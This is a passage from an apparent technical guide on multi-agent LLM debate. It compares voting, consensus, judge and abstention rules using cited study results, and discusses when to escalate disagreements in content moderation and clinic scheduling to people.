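If each agent had instead received a different third of the evidence, and every other figure in the audit stayed the same, the initial vote would still be right on 140 questions. But it would no longer be a good substitute for discussion, because each agent would have voted on partial evidence. In the evacuation example from Li and colleagues, every village leader starts out with reasons to reject North Hill, so no method of counting their votes would select it. The no-peer control would also be uninformative, because an agent that reconsiders alone still lacks two thirds of the evidence.

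A better baseline is one agent with all the evidence. If that agent gets 180 questions right and the discussion gets 142, the agents are failing to share facts or to use them. The discussion therefore needs repair, even though the same two-question gain made it look redundant in the first audit. The operator should pool the evidence before any vote. If that is impossible, for example because each agent may read only one department's files, the operator should use structured fact sharing.

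### Choosing a rule for the final answer

Majority voting is the most common rule. In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46.4% of the systems use it, while 20.6% require consensus. In the first audit, the choice of rule matters less than whether the system may decline to answer.

| Rule | Answers returned | Right | Questions for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vote | 200 | 140 (70%) | 0 |
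| Vote after discussion | 200 | 142 (71%) | 0 |
| Answer only if unanimous before discussion | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 |
| Answer only if unanimous after discussion | 170 | 136 (80%) | 30 |

The 100 questions that were split before discussion include 40 of the group's 60 errors. The 30 that were still split afterward include 24 of its 58 errors. If the reviewer is always right, reviewing the first set results in 180 right answers, and reviewing the second results in 166. Reviewing the first set therefore takes 70 more reviews to gain 14 more right answers. Five reviews per additional right answer may be worthwhile for a medical decision but too many for sorting support tickets.

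An operator can choose between these rules only if the system recorded the answers from round 0. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether programs were correct. Among the 291 programs in its round-by-round comparison, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, leaving very little disagreement to act on.

A judge can choose a minority answer that a vote would discard, but it can also overturn a right majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites earlier work in which a judge model read the whole debate and could overrule the panel. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and it lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) reports that debate preserved a lone correct solution more reliably than a judge did when a GPT-4o team and a DeepSeek-V3 team formulated optimization problems. On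 one set of problems, DeepSeek alone was right in 24% of cases and GPT-4o alone in 6%. Always taking DeepSeek's solution would therefore have been right in four out of five of these disagreements, and any judge or debate should have to beat that rule.

A system can also abstain when its calibrated probabilities leave more than one option open, as in the method of Wang and colleagues. They caution that the method's guarantee holds only on average, not for any particular case or subgroup.

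### Voting and consensus compared

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the rule for choosing the final answer matters. Three copies of Llama 3, each with an expert persona generated for the question, spoke in turn. Under the three consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, each wrote a solution, and then they voted on the solutions. Depending on the rule, each agent cast a single vote, ranked the solutions, divided points among them or approved as many as it liked. A tie led to another round, with a limit of five.

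A master's thesis by Kaesberg (2024), *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, reports the same experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds a set of hard mathematics problems and a judge, which is another copy of the model that reads the three solutions and writes the final answer. The table shows average scores for each type of rule but leaves out approval voting, because the agents approved so many solutions that 59% of the discussions on MMLU reached the limit without a decision.

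| Task | 8B model, voting | 8B model, consensus | 70B model, voting | 70B model, consensus | 70B model, judge | One 70B agent, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
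| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

With the 8B model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the first three tasks, which mainly test knowledge. Voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on the next three, which the 2025 paper classes as reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps on knowledge tasks because several agents must accept the same statement, so they have a chance to catch one agent's factual error. Voting may help on reasoning tasks because it keeps several lines of argument open until the end.

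The 70B model's results give this explanation little support. With that model, consensus beat voting by only 0.7 points on knowledge tasks and did worse on MMLU. The 26-point gap on MuSR also disappeared, because it had arisen when the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. Only the gap on SQuAD remained large, and even there the 8B model did better with voting when the passage contained the answer and better with consensus when it didn't. On mathematics, which requires reasoning, the 70B model scored almost twice as high with consensus as with voting.

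Agents also talked for longer under voting (3.38 rounds on average) than under consensus (1.42), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly when the agents had to talk for more rounds before voting, and to rise slightly with more agents. Voting and judging took about 15 times as long as a single step-by-step answer, and consensus about five times, though these timings include time spent in a queue. On five of the seven tasks, the single 70B agent beat the average for every type of rule.

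Testing the rules on questions like those the system will face is therefore safer than picking one just because a task seems to need knowledge or reasoning. Once the agents have written their solutions, the same solutions can go to both a vote and a judge, so comparing those two rules takes little extra computation.

### Inviting agents to challenge the result

Kaesberg also showed each agent the group's answer and asked whether it agreed. An agent that disagreed had to write a new answer. When agents saw only the group's answer, they disagreed about 20% of the time on three tasks and about 70% of the time on StrategyQA. When they also saw the discussion, the rate fell to around 10%, with the largest drop on StrategyQA. On average, the new answers lowered accuracy. It fell on StrategyQA and SQuAD and hardly changed on the two MMLU tests.

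When another model deliberately wrote wrong answers, the agents challenged about 60% of them on the MMLU tests, 90% on StrategyQA and 99% on SQuAD. The agents challenged answers less often when the discussion was attached, which the thesis interprets as a sign that they understood the reasoning. The experiment can't show whether a persuasive transcript also makes agents accept errors, because the deliberately wrong answers came without any discussion. An operator can test this with saved discussions that ended in a known wrong answer. Until then, a challenge is a reason to review an answer, but the challenger's new answer shouldn't automatically replace it.

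Small changes to the final vote made no measurable difference in Kaesberg's tests. Giving the voters the discussion history, background facts, the names of the agents behind each solution or their confidence scores changed the results by no more than the normal variation between runs.

### Changing the discussion itself

Some faults require changing how the agents discuss. Earlier sections covered honesty instructions for hidden dissent, fact sharing for unmentioned evidence, and the claim-and-ground format for vague reasons. A rule that always keeps the initial answer prevents collapses, but it also prevents discussion from correcting a wrong one.

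If the agents' errors are already correlated at round 0, the operator can try a mix of models, but the benefit may be small. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five different models and estimated that they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided two effective votes. Mixing models also does little to preserve disagreement once they talk, as the seven-provider panel showed. The operator has to run several models, and the weaker ones may make the stronger ones perform worse.

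If the initial answers often don't include the right one, making them more varied may help. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default design, the first speaker proposed a solution and the others mostly refined it. Making every agent draft its own solution first raised average accuracy on StrategyQA from 58.3% to 62.8%. When the agents also revised simultaneously, seeing only the previous round's solutions, voting groups gained 7.4 points over the default. Du and colleagues' standard procedure already has both features, so this remedy is mainly useful for systems where agents speak in turn.

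*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten answers and starts the discussion with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. The final answer improved less reliably. The method beat the initial vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models, although it had sampled twice as many answers. Choosing for variety can also discard useful agreement. If six of the ten answers are D and the other four are all different, the discussion starts with only one D among five.

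Calibrated confidence addresses a different fault, in which agents give right and wrong answers equal weight. The same paper trained its models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use their peers' confidence when revising. This beat the initial vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by a point or less. It also beat similar training without the confidence reward. The operator needs access to the model's weights, questions with known answers, and a budget for the training.

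Where discussion adds computation but little accuracy, the system can reserve it for the questions most likely to benefit. In the invented audit, discussing only the questions with a split initial vote would halve the number of discussions, but the 20 questions that the agents unanimously got wrong would not be discussed. *HCP-MAD* also stops a discussion if its two agents keep swapping answers or if neither changes its answer, and sends the question to another stage.

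Yoa and colleagues start with a single agent and consult others, one at a time, only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on MATH-500, this method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per question. The seven-answer vote described earlier scored 86.4% and used 5,200 tokens, so the saving in tokens is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. This check also misses confident mistakes. Across two models, answers in which every word had a probability of at least 0.99 were right only 85.5% of the time.

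### When there is no single right answer

For some questions, disagreement reflects different values. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose using the form of the disagreement to decide what happens next. They gave five copies of a model different perspectives on content moderation, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had them decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 online posts. The software then compared the agents' decisions and measured how similar their written reasons were.

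| Reasons | Decisions | Default action | Posts | Average disagreement among people (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Decide automatically and keep all the explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Disagree | Look for more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Disagree | Pass to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

The reasoning behind the last row is that agents who describe a post the same way but reach opposite decisions probably weigh the same considerations differently. More information may not settle that, so a person should decide. When their reasons also differ, the agents may have understood the post differently, and more context could help. Other rules can override these defaults, such as one that sends every legally sensitive post to a person.

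The results support the distinction between agreement and disagreement better than the one between the two kinds of disagreement, where the human scores are almost equal. The 24 posts in the second row are a reason for caution about automatic decisions, because the agents agreed on them for similar reasons although people were quite divided. The categories flagged 85% of the posts on which people strongly disagreed, but only 40% of the flagged posts were of this kind, compared with 33% for random selection. Wawer and Chudziak did not test whether passing posts to people led to better decisions.

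A healthcare study shows that forced agreement can hide differences in agents' priorities. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model represent a clinic's intake staff, care providers and schedulers. The agents rated the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime, then revised their ratings over three rounds. Before discussion, each agent clearly gave its own role's concern more weight than the others did under all four sets of clinic conditions, making 12 clear differences. Only three remained after the agents exchanged ratings, and only one after they also exchanged arguments. Several of the others reversed. A formula that moved all the ratings towards their average necessarily preserved all 12, because it never changes the ratings' order.

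These ratings affected the schedule. For one session with seven patients, averaging the ratings gave a schedule with 50 minutes of total waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. A method that guards against the worst case within the range of ratings gave one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. The two methods chose different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons. For the seven-patient session, with the study's scaling, the first schedule is better if waiting receives less than about 43% of the total weight, and the second is better if it receives more. A clinic manager can decide how much weight waiting should receive, but would not see that this choice matters if given only a single agreed schedule.

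Boresta and colleagues don't claim that the agents' ratings match those of real patients or staff, so a manager should treat them as views these people might hold and ask the people themselves. In a second experiment on emergency departments, the agents' choices between two options depended largely on which option came first, so an operator who asks a model to choose or judge should present the options in both orders.

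Passing disagreements to people has its own drawbacks. In the moderation test, 458 of the 600 posts would have gone to a person or to a further inquiry. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the sample included many contested posts, but reviewers have limited time and a harmful post may stay online while it waits. A reviewer may also know less about the case than the agents do. When a report sets out both sides, someone still has to decide, so the operator must name that person, set a deadline and specify what happens if nobody responds in time.
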